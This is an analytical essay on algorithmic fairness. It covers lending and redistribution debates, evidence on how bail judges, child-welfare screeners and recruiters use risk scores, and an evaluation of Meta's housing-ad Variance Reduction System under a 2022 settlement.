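Suppose an on-time payment adds 2 percentage points and a late one subtracts 6, so c is 3 and the break-even chance is 75%. Of 100 people in group A, 50 have a 90% chance of paying on time, 30 have an 80% chance and 20 have a 60% chance. In group B the numbers are 20, 30 and 50. The table shows how much each group's average chance changes after one round.

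| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only those with a 90% chance | +0.60 points | +0.24 points |
| Approve those with an 80% chance or better | +0.72 | +0.36 |
| Approve everyone | +0.48 | −0.24 |
| Approve everyone, with the late penalty cut to 2 points for all | +1.24 | +0.88 |
| Cut the penalty only for group B and approve everyone in B; keep the 80% cut-off in A | +0.72 | +0.88 |

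With the original penalty, the second rule is best for both groups, but group A still pulls further ahead. A stricter cut-off for group B would deny loans to people who would gain from them, and a looser one would approve people whom the loan would probably harm. The lender could narrow the gap only by choosing a worse cut-off for group A, which is levelling down. Zhang proved that if the better-off group has at least as large a share of its members above every possible chance of repayment, the best cut-off is the same for both groups and leaves that group ahead.

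Cutting the penalty more than doubles group B's gain. If the cut applies only to group B, the gap begins to close without harming anyone in group A. Zhang also simulated policymakers who put different weights on equality and on total gains. Helping only the worse-off group was generally more likely to be the best policy for those who cared more about total gains. A policymaker who cares mainly about equality can achieve it by harming group A.

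To test whether the condition holds in practice, Zhang trained a model of late payment on Massachusetts mortgages from 2017 and applied it to people who sought mortgages there in 2021. White applicants had the advantage over Black applicants at every level of predicted repayment, as the proof requires. The model used only a few features and measured trouble by a single late payment, so the data illustrate the argument but do not establish the size of the effect.

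The lender's programmers cannot change how much a late payment damages someone's credit score. Zhang suggests that a single late payment should lower the score less, and that more borrowers should be able to postpone payments during a crisis, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. These changes depend on credit-scoring companies, mortgage owners and legislators, and a fairness rule for the lender's algorithm does not apply to any of them.

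### Changing what comes before and after the decision

Zhang's approach draws on Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). Green calls the usual method formal algorithmic fairness because it examines a decision in isolation. In his view, two facts outside that decision make the conflict between fairness metrics so troubling: an oppressed group more often has the trait that counts against people, and the institution punishes people who have it. Even a perfectly accurate pretrial risk score would send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because past and present discrimination has created conditions in which they are more likely to reoffend.

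Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. They then look for changes before the decision that would reduce the disparity, and changes after it that would make an unfavourable judgement less harmful. They ask whether an algorithm could help only after completing these two steps. If the first step finds no such hierarchy, Green accepts the usual metrics.

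For pretrial detention, changes before the decision include better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduce crime. Changes after it include detaining fewer people, regardless of risk, and supporting high-risk defendants. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and have seen no increase in reoffending. Algorithms could help by finding people who qualify for housing or by automatically clearing old criminal records. Green criticises research on risk scores for usually ruling out such reforms by assuming that a judge can only release or detain.

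A team hired by a court to build a risk score cannot carry out most of this programme. The programme needs legislators and public money, so it depends on the political support that many fairness advocates hoped to do without.

### Redistribution as a technical matter

Narayanan, who was once part of the fairness movement, argues that the movement appealed to people partly because of this hope. In the United States, disputes over redistribution are partisan and rarely seem to make progress. Describing them as problems of biased software took them out of public view and put experts in charge. It also let advocates present their demands as the enforcement of existing anti-discrimination law, which is easier to argue for than a new policy.

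Narayanan calls this depoliticisation a mirage, because someone still has to decide how much to correct. In 2016 Amazon used data to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. The company said it had considered only efficiency and cost, but an investigation found that White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. No fairness metric can establish how far Amazon should have to make up for centuries of racial inequality, and a researcher can invent one that permits almost any gap between the two groups. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should settle how much Amazon has to do.

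Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Narayanan thinks the unpopularity of redistribution in the United States has since limited what such efforts can achieve, and he faults the movement for neglecting public opinion. Some advocates told him that persuasion takes too long for people who have already waited generations.

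Algorithms that favour historically marginalised groups are likely to meet resistance from some people. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,193 participants judged algorithms that treated everyone alike, favoured historically privileged groups or favoured historically marginalised ones. Participants of all political leanings and identities approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the dominant racial group split in the same way. Telling participants about past and present injustice did not change their opinions of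 algorithms that favour the marginalised.

Participants judged short descriptions of imaginary systems that did not name any group, so the results are only a rough guide to politics. Still, they suggest that Narayanan's warning applies to some interventions more than others. An explicit adjustment by race, like the one in Kasy and Abebe's COMPAS scenario, would divide people. The health algorithm's new label ranks patients partly by illness and ignores race, so it is easier to defend as equal treatment, even though it moves places from White patients to Black patients.

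### Whether work on bias is a diversion

Powles and Nissenbaum argue in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that treating bias as a computing problem hides its social causes, and that correcting the bias can do harm. For example, if a facial recognition system often fails on women of colour, developers can add more of these women's faces to the training data. The system then becomes better at surveillance, which exposes minorities in particular to further harm.

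Powles and Nissenbaum mainly object that debates about bias crowd out the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. A company that admits to some bias and promises to reduce it can present the technology as inevitable and each improvement as a victory. They think such improvements may only change whom the system harms. Narayanan, who sees many decision systems as bandages over failing institutions, calls fairness work on them "a bandage for a bandage". He notes that companies found fairness much less threatening than calls for deeper reform, and turned it into vague principles that they could satisfy with small technical changes.

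The hiring vendors that advertised their bias audits fit this account. But measuring a disparity has also been a necessary first step in some challenges to a whole system or practice. Evidence of bias led Amazon to abandon its CV screener, and Green points out that statistics on police stop-and-frisk searches supported campaigns to change or abolish the practice.

Metrics also gave campaigners legal leverage. Anti-discrimination law already covered employment and credit, so a measured gap could expose a company to liability, whereas a general objection to automated hiring had no comparable legal basis. Narayanan credits the movement with keeping this pressure on companies and governments. New York's regulators also relied on a published disparity when they challenged UnitedHealth.

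Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to test whether small fixes forestall larger reforms. A researcher would have to compare places that adopted a corrected system with similar places that rejected it, and see which changed more afterwards. But a county that chooses a risk score over abolishing cash bail was probably less willing to reform to begin with. Without such a comparison, the claim plausibly explains some companies' behaviour but is a weak reason to leave a known error in place.

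### Public control and minorities

Giving the public control of an objective would not by itself protect minorities, because a majority can choose an objective that harms them. Drawing a panel of citizens at random does not remove this problem. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, about 28% of randomly drawn panels of twelve will have no minority members (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). A panel of 100 will usually have about ten minority members, but the others can outvote them.

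Public bodies already run some of the systems that have treated people worst. Narayanan mentions that Dutch authorities used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. The Austrian algorithm that penalised only women for care duties came from a public employment service. PROGRESA, also a public programme, put a lower implied weight on indigenous households while appearing to favour them.

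Defenders of Kasy's proposal can answer that none of these systems was a fair test of it, because elections gave the public only distant control over them. Participants in the experiments by Lima and colleagues also overwhelmingly opposed algorithms that favoured the privileged, which suggests that a citizens' panel would reject open discrimination. It might well reject compensation for past discrimination too, especially where the dominant racial group held most of the seats. A minority in that position would still need rights the panel could not vote away, and measurements by group to show when someone had violated those rights.

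## Do judges, caseworkers and recruiters carry a fairness intervention through?

A judge, caseworker or recruiter usually makes the final decision, no matter who chooses the system's objective. Lawmakers often insist on this. For example, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law required humans to keep authority over high-risk decisions (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023, *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*). A fairer score therefore helps people only to the extent that these decision makers act on it.

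The four views predict different things. If technical design determines the result, a better score should produce better decisions, and any remaining problems should come from staff who override it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm making bail decisions in place of judges could cut jail populations by 42% without changing crime rates. If incentives determine the result, staff should follow a score when doing so protects them and ignore it otherwise, however accurate it is. The organisational view predicts that the same score will have different effects in different offices because habits and workloads differ. The political view predicts that staff will override a score when they disagree with its purpose, and that elected officials will use it in ways that please voters.

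Most of the field evidence concerns risk scores that nobody had adjusted for fairness. It is still relevant because the effect of an adjusted score would depend on the same judges and caseworkers.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

When Kentucky police arrest someone, a court employee calls a judge within 24 hours and describes the case. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. In 2011 the caller could also report the defendant's risk level. The level came from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, that scored each defendant from 0 to 24. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

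In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same. About 90% of cases qualified, although judges had previously waived money bail in only 32%. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. The data cover about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases that ended without money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. Judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

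Part of that rise may have come from the score, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point line. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for the group below the line and "high" for the group above it. The remaining 6.2 points or so can be attributed to the recommendation. After allowing for judges who had not previously asked for the risk level, Albright put the effect at between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants just above the line, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

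The clearest evidence comes from people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could tell without a score that these defendants were low risk, yet the recommendation raised the defendants' chance of avoiding money bail from 66% to about 81%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less costly to the judge. Suppose a released defendant has a probability p of missing court or being rearrested, and the judge would then suffer an amount of blame B. Money bail has a cost too, because some defendants cannot pay and stay in jail. If q is the probability of that and D is what it costs the judge, a judge who cares only about these costs will demand money when

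q × D < p × B.

Suppose q × D is 1 and B is 10. The judge then requires money bail from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation to release lets the judge blame the legislature when something goes wrong, B might fall to 6, which raises the threshold to about 17%. A defendant with a 15% risk would then be released without money bail, although nobody's estimate of that risk has changed.

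The same reasoning suggests that a recommendation to detain makes release riskier for the judge. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and the extra detention made little difference to the rate of pretrial misconduct.

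Albright inferred the role of blame from judges' decisions rather than measuring it. The Kentucky test shows that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it provided, but some judges may have been deferring to the legislature or avoiding the small effort of giving a reason. The election result makes blame more plausible, because public scrutiny rose and fell while the algorithm kept making recommendations.

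US Immigration and Customs Enforcement made the reverse change when it removed release recommendations from its risk tool. Albright cites a 2024 study by David Hausman that found the agency's release rate fell by half afterward. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of removing the recommendations.

These results weaken a defence that vendors sometimes offer. When Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in the health algorithm, the company replied that the algorithm's recommendation was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients. The recommendation in Kentucky still changed judges' decisions, although they also had plenty of other information.

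### One recommendation in many courthouses

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first major study of the Kentucky law, used records of more than a million criminal cases. It found that judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial releases rose only a little, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

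The law affected Black and White defendants differently. A 2019 study, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores. Kentucky's court records show that the two groups avoided money bail at nearly the same rate before the law. After it, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail. If every judge had followed the new recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

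About three-quarters of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect disappears once the analysis accounts for differences in how individual judges respond to the recommendation. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it, regardless of the defendant's race.

An imaginary state with two judges shows how this can happen. The first judge sees 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and the second sees 100 of each. Both waive money bail for 30% of defendants, regardless of race. After both receive the same new recommendation, the first judge waives money bail for 50% of each group and the second for 35%. Across the state, 48.5% of White defendants and 42.5% of Black defendants now avoid money bail, a gap of 6 percentage points, even though each judge treats the two groups alike.

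Stevenson similarly found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for differing regional trends. This is good evidence for the organisational view, although it doesn't explain why the judges differed. Judges in racially mixed counties might have expected more criticism for releasing people, in which case fear of blame would again be the cause. They also tended to work in larger counties, which differ in many other ways.

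Elsewhere, the effect of introducing risk assessment scores ranges from substantial to almost nothing. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that adopted them. Judges released more people without money bail, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Poor defendants seem to have gained most.

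In Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, researchers randomly chose which cases reached the judge with a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in more than 40 American counties. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were some signs that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, so it may have widened an existing gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial gaps. Random assignment makes this trial more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but we can't tell from one county how judges elsewhere would react.

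### Overrides that serve a different aim

Virginia gives judges a score for the risk that a person convicted of a felony will reoffend. The state explicitly intended the score to reduce its prison population. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the score, but that there was no detectable fall in imprisonment or gain in public safety. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims of their own.

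One of those aims was leniency towards the young. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less responsible for their actions. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges continued to treat young defendants leniently despite their high scores, and appeared to use the scores less over time. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may understand the score but think that other things matter besides risk.

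Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), which summarises a talk by Stevenson, reports racial disparities both in the Virginia score and in how judges applied it. Removing the disparities in the score would therefore still leave those in how judges applied it. According to CCC, an online experiment by Green and Chen (2019) found a similar pattern among ordinary people, who were more likely to adjust a risk estimate upwards when the defendant was Black.

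Defenders of technical design have a strong reply in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), which estimates the quality of judges' overrides. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Using methods designed for this problem, the paper found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

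On these figures, a court could reduce pretrial misconduct by discouraging most of its judges from overriding, while leaving the good ones alone. But "worse" here means worse at predicting misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac warn that researchers doing this kind of study can mistake a difference in aims for a prediction error. If a judge releases a risky defendant because she is the only carer for two children, the study counts the release as a failed prediction, even though the judge knew the risk and accepted it.

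Limiting discretion can correct mistakes, but it can also impose a change that has to be justified on political grounds. Forbidding overrides in Virginia would have corrected judges' mistakes and also replaced the courts' traditional view of youth with the view implied by the score.

### Screeners with information the score lacked

The best-known example of staff improving on an algorithm comes from child welfare. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family.

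Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed screeners. If the county had relied on the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. With screeners deciding, the difference was 9 points. The screeners said they considered the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

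The screeners also heard what the caller was alleging, which the tool did not use. Its score reflected the family's history in government records. Poor families tend to have longer records because they use more public services. A screener could discount a long record if the allegation was trivial, such as a child wearing a dirty coat.

The 20-point gap is hypothetical, since the county never let the score decide alone. The comparison therefore does not show whether families would have been better off without the tool. In a working paper, Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan addressed that question by comparing the county's treatment of families before and after it adopted the tool. They found that racial disparities fell. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so it would help if an independent team repeated the analysis.

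The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Suppose the gap had been 12 points when screeners worked without a score. Using the score alone would then have widened it to 20, while screeners using the score narrowed it to 9. In that case, removing either the tool or the screeners would have made the gap larger.

The gap can also narrow without children being better protected. If screeners closed the cases of some Black children whom the score had correctly identified as in danger, the gap would shrink but those children would suffer. To rule this out, researchers need to know what happened to the children whose cases were closed, not just how many cases screeners closed in each group.

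### Fair rankings and the employer's preference

In hiring, a fairness intervention often changes the order in which an employer sees candidates. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) tested this in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* by asking participants to act as employers and showing them profiles from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Some saw an ordinary ranking, while others saw one that a fairness algorithm had rearranged to place women higher.

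The fair ranking generally led participants to choose more women. How well it worked depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles, because participants had their own ideas about who suits which work.

A higher place in a ranking makes an employer more likely to notice a candidate, but the employer must still decide to hire her. Suppose a fair ranking raises the share of employers who notice a woman from 20% to 50%. If 30% of those who notice her would hire her to do their shopping, her chance of getting the job rises from 6% to 15%. If only 4% would hire her to move furniture, it rises from 0.8% to 2%. Her visibility improves by the same amount in both cases, so the ranking would get the same score on a metric based on visibility.

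Participants in an experiment like this do not have to work with the person they choose or explain the choice to a manager, so real employers might hold to their preferences more or less firmly than participants do. In real hiring, according to CCC, Cowgill (2018) documented a case where introducing an algorithm to screen CVs reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates. The algorithm had not been adjusted for fairness. It helped because the human screening it supplemented had been worse, and defenders of technical design think critics forget to compare algorithms with human decisions.

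### How hiding the group can widen the gap

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess show that a prediction which ignores sex or race can make decisions less fair, contrary to what many designers assume. This can happen when the person using the prediction knows which group someone belongs to and has exaggerated beliefs about that group.

An imaginary recruiter uses software to estimate how applicants will score on a test. The true average is 62 in group A and 58 in group B, a gap of 4 points. The recruiter correctly believes that the overall average is 60, but thinks group A averages 70 and group B 50.

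If the software ignores group membership, it predicts 60 for everyone. This agrees with what the recruiter already believed about the overall average and contains nothing about the difference between the groups, so she continues to expect 70 from A and 50 from B. If the software uses group membership, it predicts 62 and 58. A recruiter who trusts the prediction partly will move towards these figures. Her new gap is

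(1 − w) × believed gap + w × true gap,

where w is the weight she gives to the software. With a weight of 0.75, she ends up expecting 64 from A and 56 from B.

| | Prediction ignores the group | Prediction uses the group |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | 0 points | 4 points |
| Recruiter decides with its help | 20 points | 8 points |

Hiding the group is better for reducing the gap in the first row and worse in the second. The group-specific prediction also makes the recruiter more accurate, so she does not have to choose between accuracy and equality.

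The argument works only if the recruiter is mistaken and willing to learn. A recruiter who is certain of her beliefs has a w of 0 and will keep the 20-point gap whatever the software predicts. One who dislikes group B may rank its members low even after learning how well they perform. In many settings, the law would also restrict using sex or race in the prediction.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess then ran an experiment with 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about how others had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, together with the average score of earlier test-takers. The researchers randomly varied whether that average combined men and women or covered only the test-taker's own sex.

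Women had done slightly better on the test, but participants who saw a combined average for men and women generally guessed that men had. Among participants who saw an average for the test-taker's own sex, the difference between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero. The two groups differed in the direction the theory predicts.

Participants rated women lower overall for a different reason, however. They had misjudged how education relates to performance for each sex, and the women in the group were less likely to have a degree. Participants given a combined average rated men and women of the same age and education about equally. Those given separate averages rated the women higher, which reflected the women's better results. The separate averages therefore closed the overall gap but widened the gap between similar men and women. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess describe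 these results as preliminary.

### Why some staff improve a decision and others spoil it

Private information partly explains the contrast between Allegheny and the courts. Allegheny's screeners had listened to the allegation, which the tool did not have. Kentucky's judges had a short telephone call, much of it about criminal history that the checklist already counted. When people override a score without new information, the change can reflect only their own aims or errors.

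But judges don't always use extra information well. Nearly all the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm. Albright mentions their finding that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That arrest isn't evidence of the next defendant's risk, but it could easily make the judge more worried about bad press.

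Judges also risk more blame for releasing people than for detaining them, which may affect how they respond to a fairness intervention. If the intervention lowers the risk scores of a group that judges have treated too harshly, they have to release more people, and they will need some protection from blame in case one of those people commits a crime. If a designer instead equalises the groups by raising scores in the better-treated group, judges can comply by detaining more people, which rarely brings public criticism. Fear of blame could therefore lead judges to accept this levelling down more readily than an intervention that helps the harshly treated group.

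Blame probably had less to do with how little doctors corrected the health algorithm's score, because a doctor who refers one more patient for extra care runs little personal risk. Lack of time is a more likely reason, and it could affect bail judges too. But none of these studies varied how busy people were, so the effect of workload is mostly a guess.

The evidence for local habits is stronger, because Kentucky's judges diverged even though they worked under the same law and used the same checklist. Statewide or national averages can hide these differences. A fairness intervention that 80% of offices adopt may still widen the national gap if the other 20% serve most of the people it was meant to help.

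### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The Dane County trial showed that a court can randomly vary whether a judge sees a score. A larger trial could vary what the score does and who is accountable for the result. It would run in several counties with different populations and leave every final decision to the judge.

A computer would assign each case either the ordinary risk score or a version adjusted to give the groups more equal error rates. It would then determine whether the judge sees the score alone or with a recommendation. Finally, it would vary responsibility among the cases with a recommendation. In half of them, the court's published record would state that the judge had followed official policy. In the other half, the record would carry only the judge's name.

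If technical design matters most, the adjusted score should narrow the gap by about the same amount whoever takes responsibility. If incentives matter most, it should narrow the gap mainly when the record protects the judge. Large differences between counties under every condition would support the organisational view. Judges would also have to record a specific reason for each override. If most of these reasons concerned aims that the score leaves out, such as leniency towards young people, that would support the political view.

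The number of cases needed is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points between a recommendation's effect on Black defendants and its effect on White defendants, which is roughly what Kentucky's records suggest, researchers would need about 1,200 cases of each race with the recommendation and 1,200 of each without it, or some 5,000 in all. Comparing the different scores and forms of responsibility would take several times as many, and so would accounting for each judge deciding many cases. Kentucky alone produced 131,000 cases in a little over two years.

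Getting judges to agree to the trial would be harder, since the published results would show how each of them responds to blame. The trial would also have to follow defendants long enough to learn who lost a job or a home while in jail, because a smaller gap in bail decisions does little for people who still cannot get out.

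## Do firms deliver the aim of a fairness rule or only its metric?

Software chooses who sees an online ad, and no person reviews each choice, so the effect of a fairness rule depends mainly on how the company that runs the software decides to comply. The best-documented case is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which agreed in 2022 to deliver housing ads more evenly.

ProPublica had revealed nearly six years earlier that Facebook let housing marketers exclude African Americans from seeing some ads. Meta first responded by restricting targeting, in which the advertiser selects an audience. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), concern later shifted to delivery, in which Meta's software decides who within that audience sees the ad. A landlord can aim an ad at every adult in a city and still reach mostly White people, because the software takes account of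 people's interests and past activity.

The US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta gave up one of its audience-building tools for housing ads, paid a civil penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct disparities in ad delivery. The penalty was the legal maximum but trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the main burden was its promise to meet numerical targets under court supervision.

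### What the settlement measures

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the settlement uses impressions to compare two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the ad's target audience received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions of this particular ad. Then

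variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

An imaginary housing ad might produce these figures:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 10% | 15% | 65% | 10% |
| Difference | 10 points | 5 points | 15 points | 0 |

The differences add up to 30 points. That sum counts each impression that would have to move twice, so the variance is half of it, or 15%. To remove the variance, Meta would have to move 15 of every 100 impressions from White users to Black and Hispanic users. Meta calculates variance separately for gender, which users report, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes.

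The settlement compares who sees an ad with who saw ads in the past, so heavy users count for more. If 100 men each saw 2,000 ads last month and 100 women each saw 1,000, the men's eligible ratio is two-thirds. An ad then has no variance if two-thirds of its views go to men, even though half the audience is women.

Meta's targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at most 10% or at most 5%, so not every ad has to meet a limit. In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three steps during 2023. An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks the results. The table gives the first and last targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with coverage from Guidehouse's report on the first period and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

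| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Coverage, first period | Target from December 2023 | Coverage, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target. A company that did only the minimum would have beaten them by less, though some margin is prudent when missing a target means returning to court.

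The review was limited in scope. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and recalculated coverage for the real ads, and its results matched Meta's figures exactly. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test ads. Imana and colleagues point out that it also received no information about what the system cost advertisers.

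### How the system changes who sees an ad

Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins, where

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta chooses each bid for them.

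The VRS multiplies the bid. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.05, so its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25. A shoe ad worth 0.28 would beat it. If the housing ad has so far reached too few people like this user, the VRS might multiply its bid by 1.3, raising its total value to 0.31 so that it wins. If it has reached too many, a multiplier of 0.7 would cut its total value to 0.19. The software that decides whether to raise or lower the bid receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender.

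In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe the design from inside Meta. The system significantly improved the fairness metric in online tests, and Meta then applied it to housing ads for all its American users.

Raising or lowering a bid can reduce the number of impressions a fixed budget buys, because higher bids win more expensive impressions and lower bids miss cheap ones. The advertiser doesn't see the multiplier or its effect on the price.

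### What happened to reach and cost

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS, and once undeclared. Real housing ads must be declared, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected some of these ads to reach strongly skewed audiences without the VRS. The hair ad, for instance, was likely to go mainly to Black women.

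Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Six ads, two traits (race and gender) and three separate audiences made 36 pairs.

The VRS did what the settlement required. In all 18 race tests, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. Variance by gender needed less correction, because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

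But mean reach, the average number of different people who saw an ad, fell by 9.82%. Since the budgets were equal, this drop largely explains why the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%.

The loss did not always bring a gain for the group that had been missing out, which is levelling down in a working commercial system. In four of the six tests of the hair ad, fewer people in both groups saw it once the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot without a matching gain for the other.

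Meta collects $20 from a $20 campaign whether the ad reaches 1,000 people or 900. The lost reach hurts advertisers and the people who never see the ad, so Meta has little financial reason to look for a method that loses less of it. Meta could lose money only if advertisers noticed the higher cost and spent less, and it doesn't show them how much of the cost comes from the VRS. This fits the view that deployers meet a rule in the way that costs them least, but it is not evidence that anyone at Meta chose to reduce reach. Engineers with a variance target and no reach target could have arrived at the same design without considering profits.

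### The same system without a legal target

In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, Meta also promised to extend the method from housing ads to employment and credit ads, although the settlement did not require this (Austin, 2022).

Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad under each label on three audiences. When they declared it as a housing ad, it went to Black users 43–44% of the time, close to their estimated eligible ratio of 42%. It went to Black users 55–60% of the time when declared as an employment or credit ad, and 60–65% when undeclared. Variance under the voluntary employment and credit labels stayed above the 10% limit for housing.

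The ad and the company were the same in each case, and Meta says it uses the same framework for all three categories. The most obvious difference is that only housing had legally binding targets. Meta has published no targets for jobs and credit, so it did not break a stated commitment. The comparison covers only one kind of ad, but it is some of the most direct evidence that legal pressure affected how hard a firm worked on fairness.

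### What the terms leave open

When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets, it said it would ensure that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery". The targets require something narrower, since an algorithm that showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance.

An imaginary ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, once each, in an audience that is half male and half female. The table shows four ways to equalise impressions and whether each satisfies two stricter rules.

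| Response | Men / women reached | Equal impressions? | Equal reach? | Equal reach with no drop in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the ad 200 more times to women who have already seen it | 600 / 400 | Yes | No | No |
| Stop showing it to 200 men | 400 / 400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replace 100 men with 100 women | 500 / 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reach 200 more women | 600 / 600 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

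All four satisfy the settlement's metric. Counting people rules out the first, which helps no new women, and a floor on total reach rules out the second. Even the strictest rule permits the third, in which 100 men lose out. A regulator that wanted the fourth would have to forbid any fall in the number of men reached, and somebody would then have to pay to reach 200 extra people.

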